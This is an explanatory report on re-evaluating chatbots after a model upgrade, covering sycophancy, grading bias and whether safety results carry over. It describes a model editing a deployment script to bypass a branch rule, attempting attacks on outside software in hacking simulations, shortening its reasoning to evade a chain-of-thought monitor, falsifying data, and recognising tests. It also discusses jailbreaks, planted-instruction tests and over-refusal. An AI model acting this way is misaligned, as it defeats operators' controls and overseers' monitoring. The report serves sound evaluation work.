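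Some flattery appears only after several exchanges. SYCON Bench, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* also reviews, measures how quickly and how often a model changes its position under pressure. Testers should give both models the same earlier messages, or the conversations will diverge and the comparison will no longer be paired. They also need cases in which the user's objection is correct. Suppose that when users objected, the old model abandoned 30 of 100 right answers and corrected 70 of 100 wrong ones. A new model that abandons only 10 right answers but corrects only 40 wrong ones changes its answers less often whether or not the user is right, which would look like an improvement in a test containing only mistaken objections. OpenAI's experience with memory is a reason to run these tests with memory both on and off.

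An evaluation of caveats needs to check whether the answers with and without them are correct. Suppose that on 1,000 questions the old model answers 600 without a caveat and gets 30 of those wrong, or 5 per cent. The new model answers 800 without one and gets 64 wrong, or 8 per cent. Its overall accuracy could still have risen from 80 to 85 per cent, if wrong answers with a caveat fell from 170 to 86. But people who trust the answers that sound certain will be misled more often. This matters for updates such as GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI designed to use fewer caveats. Its reported drop in factual errors is a good sign, but doesn't show whether the remaining errors come with a caveat.

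The best system-prompt instructions to test are those that software can verify, such as a word limit, a required language or a subject that the assistant must not raise. An assistant usually has several instructions at once. If each of five holds in 97 per cent of conversations, and failures are independent, all five hold in only 86 per cent. Testers should therefore check the instructions together, again after ten or more exchanges, and again when a user asks the assistant to ignore them. Scoring each reply both strictly and leniently also helps. In the square-bracket test, a lenient score that ignored capital letters would have shown that the model still understood the request, while the strict score would have shown that the operator's software was about to break.

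### Comparing answers in pairs

Qualities such as clarity or condescension are hard to count, so testers show a grader the old and new models' answers to the same request and ask which is better on one named quality, allowing ties. If testers asked only which answer was better overall, each grader would have to decide how much tone, accuracy and length should matter.

Graders shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. They may favour whichever answer they see first, so a model grader should judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it picks the answer shown first both times, the result counts as a tie. Judging every pair twice would take people too long, so testers can randomise the order for each person and have two people judge every pair.

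Model grading is cheap enough for thousands of pairs, but a model may give higher scores to answers written in its own style. Testers can have people judge a random sample of 200 pairs. They should then check whether the model agrees with people about as often as two people agree with each other. If people agree on 75 per cent of pairs, a model grader that agrees with them on 72 per cent is doing about as well as another person would. Testers should check agreement separately for pairs the old model wins and pairs the new model wins, since a grader biased towards one of them could still have high average agreement.

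Both people and models tend to prefer longer answers. Suppose a grader compares 400 pairs without ties:

| | Pairs | New answer preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New answer longer** | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| **New answer shorter** | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| **All** | 400 | 235 | 59% |

The new model wins 59 per cent of comparisons, with a 95 per cent interval from about 54 to 64. But it wrote the longer answer in three quarters of them. It won 65 per cent of comparisons when its answer was longer and 40 per cent when it was shorter. Weighting the two groups equally gives (65 + 40)/2 = 52.5 per cent, an estimate of its win rate if its answer were longer only half the time. The interval for this estimate is about 47 to 58 per cent, so there is no longer clear evidence that graders prefer the new model for anything but length.

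A more precise version uses the actual difference in length. Testers fit a logistic regression, a formula for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × d

Here p is the probability that the grader prefers the new answer, and d is the logarithm of the new answer's length divided by the old one's. The coefficient b measures how strongly relative length affects the grader's preference. When the answers are equally long, d is zero and the formula gives a corrected win rate of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). For example, a = 0.1 gives 52.5 per cent.

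Correcting for length can hide real improvements. An answer about a medicine may be longer because it includes a warning that the old answer left out, and a grader is right to prefer it. The requests on which the new model writes less may also differ from the others in subject or difficulty. Testers should therefore report the win rates with and without the correction. If the two differ, testers can ask both models for answers of about the same length and grade those. This tests directly whether length explains the preference, but it changes the behaviour they set out to measure.

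Even after testers correct for length, a grader who sees the user's opinion may favour answers that agree with it. *PARROT* summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that preference models, which developers train on human comparisons, give higher scores to answers that match the user's beliefs. Testers can remove the opinion from the request before showing it to the grader, or have the grader judge each answer against a list of facts. The opposite-opinion test doesn't require a preference, because the grader only has to record which side each answer supports.

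## Whether earlier safety results still hold after the change

Safety tests measure whether a model helps people who want to do harm, whether it protects users at risk, and whether it stays within the limits its operator sets. Repeating all of them for every new model is expensive, so an operator will want to know which earlier results still apply to the new model.

### What a safety result describes

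A safety result applies to a specific combination of model, system prompt, settings, safeguards and test inputs. A small change in any of these can change the result a lot. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into outside open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

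The same instruction can also affect two models differently. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when it had to ask for the user's approval cut the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. An operator that relied on the Sol result would have greatly overestimated the instruction's benefit for Astra.

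The test material carries over, including the prompts, the harness and the limits set in advance. Results about ordinary software may carry over too. A payment system that rejects every transfer above $100 will do so whichever model sends the request, unless the model can alter the system or find a way round it. When OpenAI simulated its own staff using Astra for programming, a rule in one task allowed new code to go live only from the project's main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to add an exception, then tried to deploy. If an earlier model had always stopped at that rule, testers could have thought the rule more secure than it was.

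Results about what the model itself refuses, says or attempts don't carry over, because the new model may behave differently for several reasons. Testers can still use them to decide where to look first.

### New post-training

Refusals come from post-training, so different post-training can teach a model to refuse different things. Two open models are a clear example because both started from the same pre-trained network, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters. Alibaba trained one as an assistant, and DeepSeek trained the other on reasoning examples from its larger R1 model.

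*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested both versions on OR-Bench, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful. DeepSeek's version gave harmful answers to 15.7 per cent of the harmful requests, while Alibaba's gave none. Both refused fewer than 0.2 per cent of the harmless requests, so a test of over-refusal alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

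Safety improvements can also be lost between two versions from the same developer. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting restrictions, but its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at staying within users' limits and at explaining what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it cancelled the release. One plausible explanation is that training a model to persist also makes it more likely to carry on when it should stop.

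### Greater ability

A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful request and succeeds. Suppose the old model attempts 10 per cent of harmful requests and succeeds in 5 per cent of those attempts, so it causes harm in 0.5 per cent of cases. If the new model attempts only 5 per cent but succeeds in 60 per cent of those attempts, it causes harm in 3 per cent of cases, even though it refuses more often.

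Success rates can change quickly between models. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious, recently disclosed security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded in running code of its own choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the default, so they show what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

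Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports results from AISI's simulated hacking exercises, run with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The 60 runs in Astra's system card imply a rate of only 12 per cent, so AISI presumably used different scenarios or counted attacks differently.

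GPT-5.5's result of zero could mean that it respected the limits, that it tried and failed, or that its smaller set of tests missed the behaviour. Testers should therefore record attempts and successes separately. If an old model tried 20 attacks and failed at all of them, its lack of skill prevented the harm, and a more capable model may succeed.

### Wider understanding

The examples developers use to teach refusals cover far fewer languages and formats than pre-training does. A small model may be unable to interpret a harmful request in a rare language, a simple cipher or a photograph, so it gives a useless answer that the test counts as safe. A larger model may be able to interpret the same request, but its refusal training may not extend to that language or format.

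Google widened the range of inputs to Bard in 2023, when it used PaLM 2 to add new languages. Al Hasan and Biswas note that models' protections often depend on the language, and they tested only in English. OpenAI did something similar in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 became better at reading signs and labels in photographs. GPT-6.2 may be able to read a harmful instruction in a picture that GPT-6 couldn't make out. In both cases, the older results cover less of what users can send, though this doesn't prove that safety got worse.

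An operator can read the old model's safe answers to check whether it refused harmful requests or just misunderstood them. Suppose it refused 60 of 100 harmful requests in a rare language and misunderstood the other 40. Its safety score would be 100 per cent, but only the 60 refusals give any reason to expect the new model to refuse.

### A different threshold for refusing

Developers try to reduce over-refusal because it annoys users. Al Hasan and Biswas give the example of Llama 2 declining to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program. But training a model to refuse less can make it more likely to answer harmful requests.

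A hypothetical model gives each request a risk score and refuses everything above a threshold. Scores average 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. Because the two groups overlap, no threshold separates them perfectly.

| | Threshold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| **Same model, higher threshold** | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
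| **Better model, harmful requests average 3** | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |

Raising the threshold cuts over-refusal by more than half but nearly doubles the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A model that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can reduce both.

Between Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2 models, both with about 7 billion parameters, harmful answers on OR-Bench fell from 4.3 to 0.3 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.9 to 2.9 per cent. In Qwen 2.5, those refusals fell to 0.8 per cent and harmful answers stayed rare, so Alibaba seems to have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just changed how readily it refuses.

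Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across the 21 models they studied (r = −0.03). There could still be a trade-off between the two within a single model, since models differ so much in how well they judge requests that a comparison across models can hide it.

OpenAI had to adjust the threshold in the other direction for GPT-6.2. According to its system card, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, the company changed how readily the models refuse high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. After such an adjustment, an operator should also repeat its over-refusal tests, even if it ran them on an earlier version of the new model.

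### Safeguards built around the old model

A filter that checks a chatbot's answers learns from examples, many of which may come from the old model. The new model may phrase harmful help differently, spread it over several answers or bury it in a long technical document. The filter may therefore catch a smaller share of harmful answers, even though its software hasn't changed.

Some monitors also read the model's chain of thought, so they depend on the model writing down what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In one test, telling Astra about the monitor led it to shorten its reasoning, which sometimes let it escape detection. The GPT-6.2 card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. A detection rate measured on GPT-5.6 Sol therefore can't be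 used for either model.

OpenAI says its safeguards for GPT-5.6 are "adapted to each model's capability profile". An operator that keeps its existing filter after an upgrade should at least test it on harmful answers from the new model.

### Evaluation awareness

Even if an operator repeats every test, a more capable model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may then behave better in the test than with real users, so a score from a more aware model is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a less aware one.

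Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests and misbehaves in a share *r* of the others, then

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − a) × r

If the models never misbehave in tests they recognise, an old model that recognises 5 per cent of tests and misbehaves in 2 per cent of tests has a true misbehaviour rate of about 2.1 per cent. A new model that also misbehaves in 2 per cent of tests but recognises 60 per cent of them has a true rate of 5 per cent.

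Perfect scores lose even more of their value when a model can tell that it is being tested. A model that misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it is unaware of being tested has only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 tests without a failure. If it recognises 90 of them as tests and behaves well in those, its chance rises to 60 per cent, so a perfect score does little to rule out a problem.

These examples are based on a worst-case assumption, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. OpenAI therefore also looks for cases where the model's reasoning about how it is being graded or watched seems to determine what it does. Another model judges this from the chain of thought, but its judgement can't prove that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

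OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same past programming tasks from its own staff and measured how often each model mentioned being tested. Astra did so in its reasoning in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out tasks on which either model had shown signs of knowing it was being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags than Sol. This suggests that Astra's stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain its lower number of flags.

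A model can also recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Transformer, a publication on AI, points out that Astra writes down less of its thinking than its predecessors, so it may recognise tests more often than the stated rate suggests.

Results depend heavily on the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of runs at the "xhigh" effort setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given the model's awareness and only three days of testing.

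A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking exercises were simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets only because it believed nothing was real. This would be only partly reassuring, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their limits.

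OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The scores therefore give OpenAI less reason to be confident in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6, though they don't show that GPT-6.2 behaves worse with real users. Mowshowitz's view that the similar scores are a sign OpenAI is losing ground goes further than this evidence.

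### Evaluation awareness and size

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model's awareness of being tested grows with its size. They recorded the internal activations of 15 open models, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, as each processed prompts about being tested and prompts about ordinary use. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a probe, a simple detector for test-like input. They then scored how well the probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones in another set of 400, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

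Chaudhary and colleagues reported that the signal grew with model size according to a power law, which could be used to predict the awareness of larger models. But they left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the power law and which they suspected had seen test data during training.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same basic method on 11 models and included more sizes from each family. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test. The probe scores didn't rise steadily:

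| Family | Probe score, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) | 0.87, 0.69 |

With 400 prompts, chance can move each score by about 0.05, which may explain some of the ups and downs in Qwen. The fall in Gemma 2 is too large to explain that way. Manek's results contradict the idea that awareness follows the same curve with size in all models, though it may still grow with size in some. An operator therefore can't calculate a new model's awareness from its parameter count.

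A probe can show that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. When Manek asked the models directly whether a prompt came from a test, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters was right 47.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, despite its high probe score. A model's answers may therefore not reveal all the information a probe can find in it.

Manek found that the signal was clearest near the end of the network in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model but near the beginning in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. If other signals move the same way, a safeguard that reads internal activity in the old model's final layers could miss them in a larger model.

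### What stays similar within a family

The best evidence that some safety results may carry over comes from an audit that Al Hasan and Biswas published in May 2026. They tested 21 open models, including several generations of Llama and Qwen, on four public test sets: OR-Bench; XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe prompts; ToxiGen, which contains hate speech about different groups; and BOLD, which contains mostly harmless prompts about people. The models gave more than 7.1 million answers. Two of the 21, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion, also labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful one, so they graded their own answers too.

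Al Hasan and Biswas concluded that refusals and harmful answers were steadier within model families than between them, across generations and sizes. They think post-training matters more than architecture or size. Their results for Llama and Qwen show how far this holds:

| Model and parameters | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Harmful answers, OR-Bench | Harmless requests refused, ToxiGen |
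|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 10.4% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 11.1% | 0.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.7% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.3% | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 1.5, 7 billion | 0.9% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion | 2.9% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.4% |

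On ToxiGen, Qwen's refusal rate hardly changed over three generations. Llama's smaller models refused more often than Qwen's in every generation, but their rate varied. Llama 3 refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as Llama 2, and Llama 3.1 then halved the rate. On OR-Bench, the largest Llama model's refusal behaviour appears closer to that of an early Qwen model than to that of earlier Llama models.

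The statistical support is also weak. The test for a difference between families gave p = 0.07 for refusals and p = 0.14 for harmful answers, so neither result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The published figures match a comparison of only six models on ToxiGen, three from each family. Harmful answers were so rare in that comparison, at about 0.1 per cent or less, that the models could differ only slightly.

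The counts of harmful answers also depend on the judge. The two judges' results had a correlation of 0.99 on over-refusal but only 0.36 on harmful answers. One judge labelled Llama 3.1's answers harmful for 0.11 per cent of ToxiGen's harmful prompts, and the other for 1.12 per cent. To see which judge was more reliable, one of the researchers read 50 answers on which the judges had disagreed, and reported agreeing with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. These figures can't both be right if the judges gave different labels to all 50 answers, because the researcher could have agreed with only one judge on each.

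As with accuracy, an average can hide worse results for particular groups. Llama 3.1 refused 8.6 per cent of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall but 16.3 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people.

This evidence gives an operator moving to the next model in a family some reason to expect similar responses to plain requests, but not enough to skip testing. It gives even less reason to expect this when the operator changes supplier, as the two versions of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model show.

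Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that robustness rose from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell below Opus 4.8's level at Fable 5.1. The conditions weren't identical throughout, so part of the drop may not come from the model.

The two studies are compatible. Al Hasan and Biswas mostly used prompts that a model can answer or refuse at once, while Franco measured resistance to deliberate pressure. A model family could keep responding to plain requests in the same way while becoming easier or harder to manipulate. The studies also tested models from different developers. Models can differ less within families than between them and still differ greatly within one family, as Llama's results show. An operator should therefore expect jailbreak results to be the least likely to hold after an upgrade, because a small change in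 training may be enough to expose a new weakness.

### Whether larger models are safer

Comparing the old and new versions of a chatbot can't show whether size itself improves safety, because the developer usually changes the training as well. Comparing models of different sizes from the same generation is more informative, since their training is likely to be more similar.

The results for larger models are mixed. Among DeepSeek's R1 models, the rate of harmful answers on OR-Bench fell from 29.7 per cent with 7 billion parameters to 15.7 per cent with 32 billion. Qwen 2.5 had almost no room to improve, because its 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers to only 0.2 per cent of harmful requests. Llama's rate rose from 0.5 to 4.4 per cent between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models in the audit, but the larger model was a later version, so its training may explain the increase.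 On ToxiGen, the larger Llama model gave slightly fewer harmful answers than the smaller one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models don't get steadily safer as they get more capable either. In the office tasks without the approval instruction, the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes was 19.7 per cent for Luna, the cheapest model, 13.5 per cent for Terra and 18.8 per cent for Sol, the flagship. Terra was also the safest when given the instruction. Without parameter counts, the results show only that the most capable and expensive model wasn't the safest.

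A larger model probably helps with some failures more than others. A model that refuses to stop a Python process has misunderstood the request, and better understanding should fix that. It should also help a model notice harmful intent that becomes clear only over a long conversation. But it won't fix a model that already understands a limit and ignores it, and more skill could make such a model more dangerous because it can find more ways past the limit.

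Astra's results fit this distinction. In AISI's tests, it often considered the limits of its task, but sometimes took actions it had concluded were out of scope. It also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's office tasks, and OpenAI credits its alignment improvements to changes in training, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters on the day of Astra's release that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

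## Repeating the safety tests

Refusals, care with vulnerable users and honesty depend on training, so an operator has to test them again when it changes the underlying model. OpenAI publishes its results in system cards. The cards for ChatGPT's models from December 2025 to November 2026 report many improvements but also some worse results, including on tests of protections for teenagers.

### The tests and how they are scored

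| Test | What the model receives | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Requests for help with crime, or for hateful or sexual text | An answer that breaks the developer's policy |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | A refusal, or an answer too vague to use |
| Jailbreaks | Harmful requests from a simulated attacker who keeps changing tactics | Real help with the harmful goal |
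| Hidden instructions | Emails, web pages or tool results containing planted commands | Obeying a planted command |
| Users under 18 | Risky requests from a teenager's account | An answer that breaks the stricter rules for teenagers |
| Mental health and emotional reliance | Conversations with someone in distress or very attached to the chatbot | Feeding a delusion, assisting self-harm or encouraging dependence |
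| Invented facts | Questions on which errors are common or costly | A false claim |
| Honesty about work | Tasks with a missing file, a broken tool or an impossible goal | Inventing a result or claiming success |

OpenAI tests for disallowed content with conversations from real ChatGPT use, chosen because its existing models handled them badly. Another model grades each answer against OpenAI's policy. The score is the share of answers that break no rule, so 0.95 means 5 answers in 100 failed. OpenAI runs this test without the filters that surround the model in ChatGPT. An operator should run it without filters to see how the model behaves, and again with them to see what users could receive.

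A jailbreak score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts the attacker had. A model with a 99 per cent chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, has a 37 per cent chance of resisting all of 100 attempts. OpenAI therefore reports its multi-turn jailbreak test at several attacker "budgets". It warns that the results vary more at high budgets and calls them "directional rather than definitive".

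Tests with hidden instructions can overstate a model's resistance because they cover only known attacks. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, reports that GPT-5.2 Instant resisted 99.7 per cent of commands planted in simulated emails, up from 57.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 Instant. But the test cases came from the same collection as the training data, and OpenAI acknowledges that the score doesn't show how well the model would resist new attacks.

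OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests in October 2025, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The emotional reliance test checks for answers that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The standard version grades only the last answer in a fixed conversation. In a newer version, a simulated user responds to the model, and the test grades every answer.

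Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. In the newer version, a score of 0.90 means that one answer in ten broke the rules. If failures were independent, about 35 per cent of ten-answer conversations would have none. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share would be higher. An operator should report both the share of answers that broke the rules and the share of conversations that contain at least one such answer.

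The same problem arises with invented facts. OpenAI uses a grading model with web access to find false claims, and reports both the share of claims that are false and the share of answers with at least one false claim. If 1 per cent of claims are false, about 10 per cent of answers with ten claims contain an error, compared with 18 per cent of answers with twenty. A new model that writes longer answers can therefore make errors in more of them, even if each claim is as reliable as before.

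To test whether a model is honest about its work, OpenAI gives it a task it can't complete. For example, OpenAI removes the image that a question refers to, makes every web search return an error, or sets an impossible programming task. An honest model explains the problem. OpenAI also has another model read the chain of thought from a large sample of real conversations and look for differences between what the model did and what it told the user.

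### Why over-refusal belongs in the same table

A model could get a perfect score for disallowed content by refusing every request, including harmless ones, or a perfect score for over-refusal by answering everything, so developers need to report both rates together, for the same version of the model at the same settings. If the rates come from different versions, the developer may have made the model stricter between the tests, in which case no version that users could receive would have had both scores.

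The two kinds of error also affect different numbers of people. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and 20,000 harmless ones that look similar. Its new model answers 5 per cent of the harmful requests instead of 10 per cent, but refuses 5 per cent of the harmless ones instead of 2 per cent. The upgrade prevents 50 harmful answers a day and adds 600 mistaken refusals. That may be a good trade if the harmful answers concern weapons, but a bad one if they concern rude jokes. An operator should therefore calculate both rates for each subject.

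The GPT-5.2 card and the August 2026 card for ChatGPT's GPT-5.6 models have no separate over-refusal test, but the GPT-5.2 card has some indirect evidence. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the slower reasoning version, followed OpenAI's rules on hacking in 96.6 per cent of cases taken from real use, up from 86.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Its answers to harmless security questions became slightly less concrete, which suggests that the extra caution made it slightly less helpful. OpenAI gives no figure for this effect.

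GPT-5.2 Instant, by contrast, refused fewer requests for sexual text. OpenAI added safeguards outside the model to limit such text for adults, and reported that its existing protections still worked for users it knew to be minors.

### GPT-5.2 Instant

OpenAI summarised GPT-5.2's results for disallowed content as generally equal to or better than GPT-5.1's. For the Instant version, which gave ChatGPT's quick answers, the results by category were mixed:

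| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.883 | 0.995 | 11.7% → 0.5% |
| Self-harm | 0.925 | 0.938 | 7.5% → 6.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.938 | 5.5% → 6.2% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.957 | 0.935 | 4.3% → 6.5% |
| Help with illegal acts | 0.853 | 0.827 | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Harassment | 0.836 | 0.770 | 16.4% → 23.0% |
| Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 | 10.3% → 19.8% |

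The simple average over the card's 11 categories fell only slightly, from 0.922 to 0.916, although mental health failures nearly disappeared and failures on hate nearly doubled. The card gives no margins of error, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as its predecessor in every category, and it got better at refusing hateful content. The other GPT-5.2 model, released the same day, got worse at refusing it. An operator therefore needs to test the version that will answer its users.

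GPT-5.2 Instant also did worse on a jailbreak test that adds known tricks to harmful requests. Its score fell from 0.976 to 0.878, which means its failure rate rose about fivefold, from 2.4 to 12.2 per cent. OpenAI found that some of these failures were grading errors. The rest seemed to reflect a real decline in performance in some cases involving illegal acts, which OpenAI promised to investigate. The model still did slightly better than the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, which scored 0.850.

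The honesty results, which cover only the Thinking version, were similarly uneven:

| Deception test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken web search | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible programming tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

In the strict version of the missing-image test, the prompt might tell the model to reply only with a whole number, and GPT-5.2 usually made one up. OpenAI believes the model put the format instruction ahead of admitting that it couldn't see an image. The flexible version's results partly support this. GPT-5.2 still invented answers more often than its predecessor, but the increase was much smaller than in the strict version.

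The fall in real conversations matters more to most users. But if a company's software reads figures from photographed receipts and accepts only a number as a reply, the company could have seen many more invented figures after the upgrade. The company could reduce the problem by also allowing a reply such as "no image".

### The August 2026 models

The August card compares GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which they replaced. These are the results for adults that changed most, together with two that hardly changed:

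| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illegal acts | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Self-harm, last answer | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |

Sol did significantly worse on sexual content and gore. OpenAI responded to the sexual content result with a filter that keeps graphic erotic text from reaching users. Luna, the cheaper model, did better than Sol in both categories.

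An operator that tested self-harm answers only in fixed conversations would have missed a decline from Sol's predecessor to Sol. In that test, which graded only the last answer, the two models scored almost the same. With a simulated user, 9.9 per cent of Sol's answers were bad, compared with 3.3 per cent of its predecessor's, and OpenAI confirmed that the difference was statistically significant.

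OpenAI released Sol anyway, after a trial with some real users found no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The trial is relevant because the simulated users were deliberately difficult and may not be typical of real ones. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary use, and the card doesn't give the number of them in the trial, so the trial may have been too small to detect even a tripling of failures. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the results from real and simulated users differed.

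The results are less discouraging over a longer period. The May update of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.852 on the same test, below both GPT-5.6 models. The June update scored much higher, and Sol's score was below June's by a little more than half of that gain.

The August models made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI tested them on typical factual questions, on conversations in which users had flagged an error, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's error rates were about 60 per cent lower on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60 per cent lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30 per cent lower on the other two sets.

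OpenAI also corrects its health scores for length, because graders give points for each relevant item and a longer answer can include more of them. On HealthBench Professional, a test of questions from clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters over 2,000. Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

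### Teenagers' results in August and October

The August card was OpenAI's first with separate scores for users under 18. The two GPT-5.6 models did better than the June model on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges (0.865 for Sol and 0.857 for Luna, up from 0.725) and on eating disorders (0.808 and 0.810, up from 0.635). They scored slightly lower on emotional reliance, at 0.921 and 0.927 compared with 0.937.

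OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences, which is hard to reconcile with a 17-point rise on eating disorders unless the test had fewer than about 50 conversations. But scores of 0.808 and 0.810 are too close to come from one run of such a small test. Either the statement doesn't apply to every category, or OpenAI allowed for some variation that it doesn't explain in the card.

When GPT-6 replaced GPT-5.6 in ordinary chat in October, OpenAI reported large losses in two of these categories:

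| Test for users under 18 | Model | August | October | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Luna | 0.984 | 0.904 | 1.6% → 9.6% |
| Emotional reliance | Sol | 0.921 | 0.770 | 7.9% → 23.0% |
| Emotional reliance | Luna | 0.927 | 0.734 | 7.3% → 26.6% |

Luna's failures on sexual content rose sixfold, from 1.6 to 9.6 per cent of test cases, although its score fell by only 8 points. Failures on emotional reliance roughly tripled for Sol and rose to 3.6 times their earlier level for Luna. Luna's October scores apply only to the version in use before OpenAI's 29 October update.

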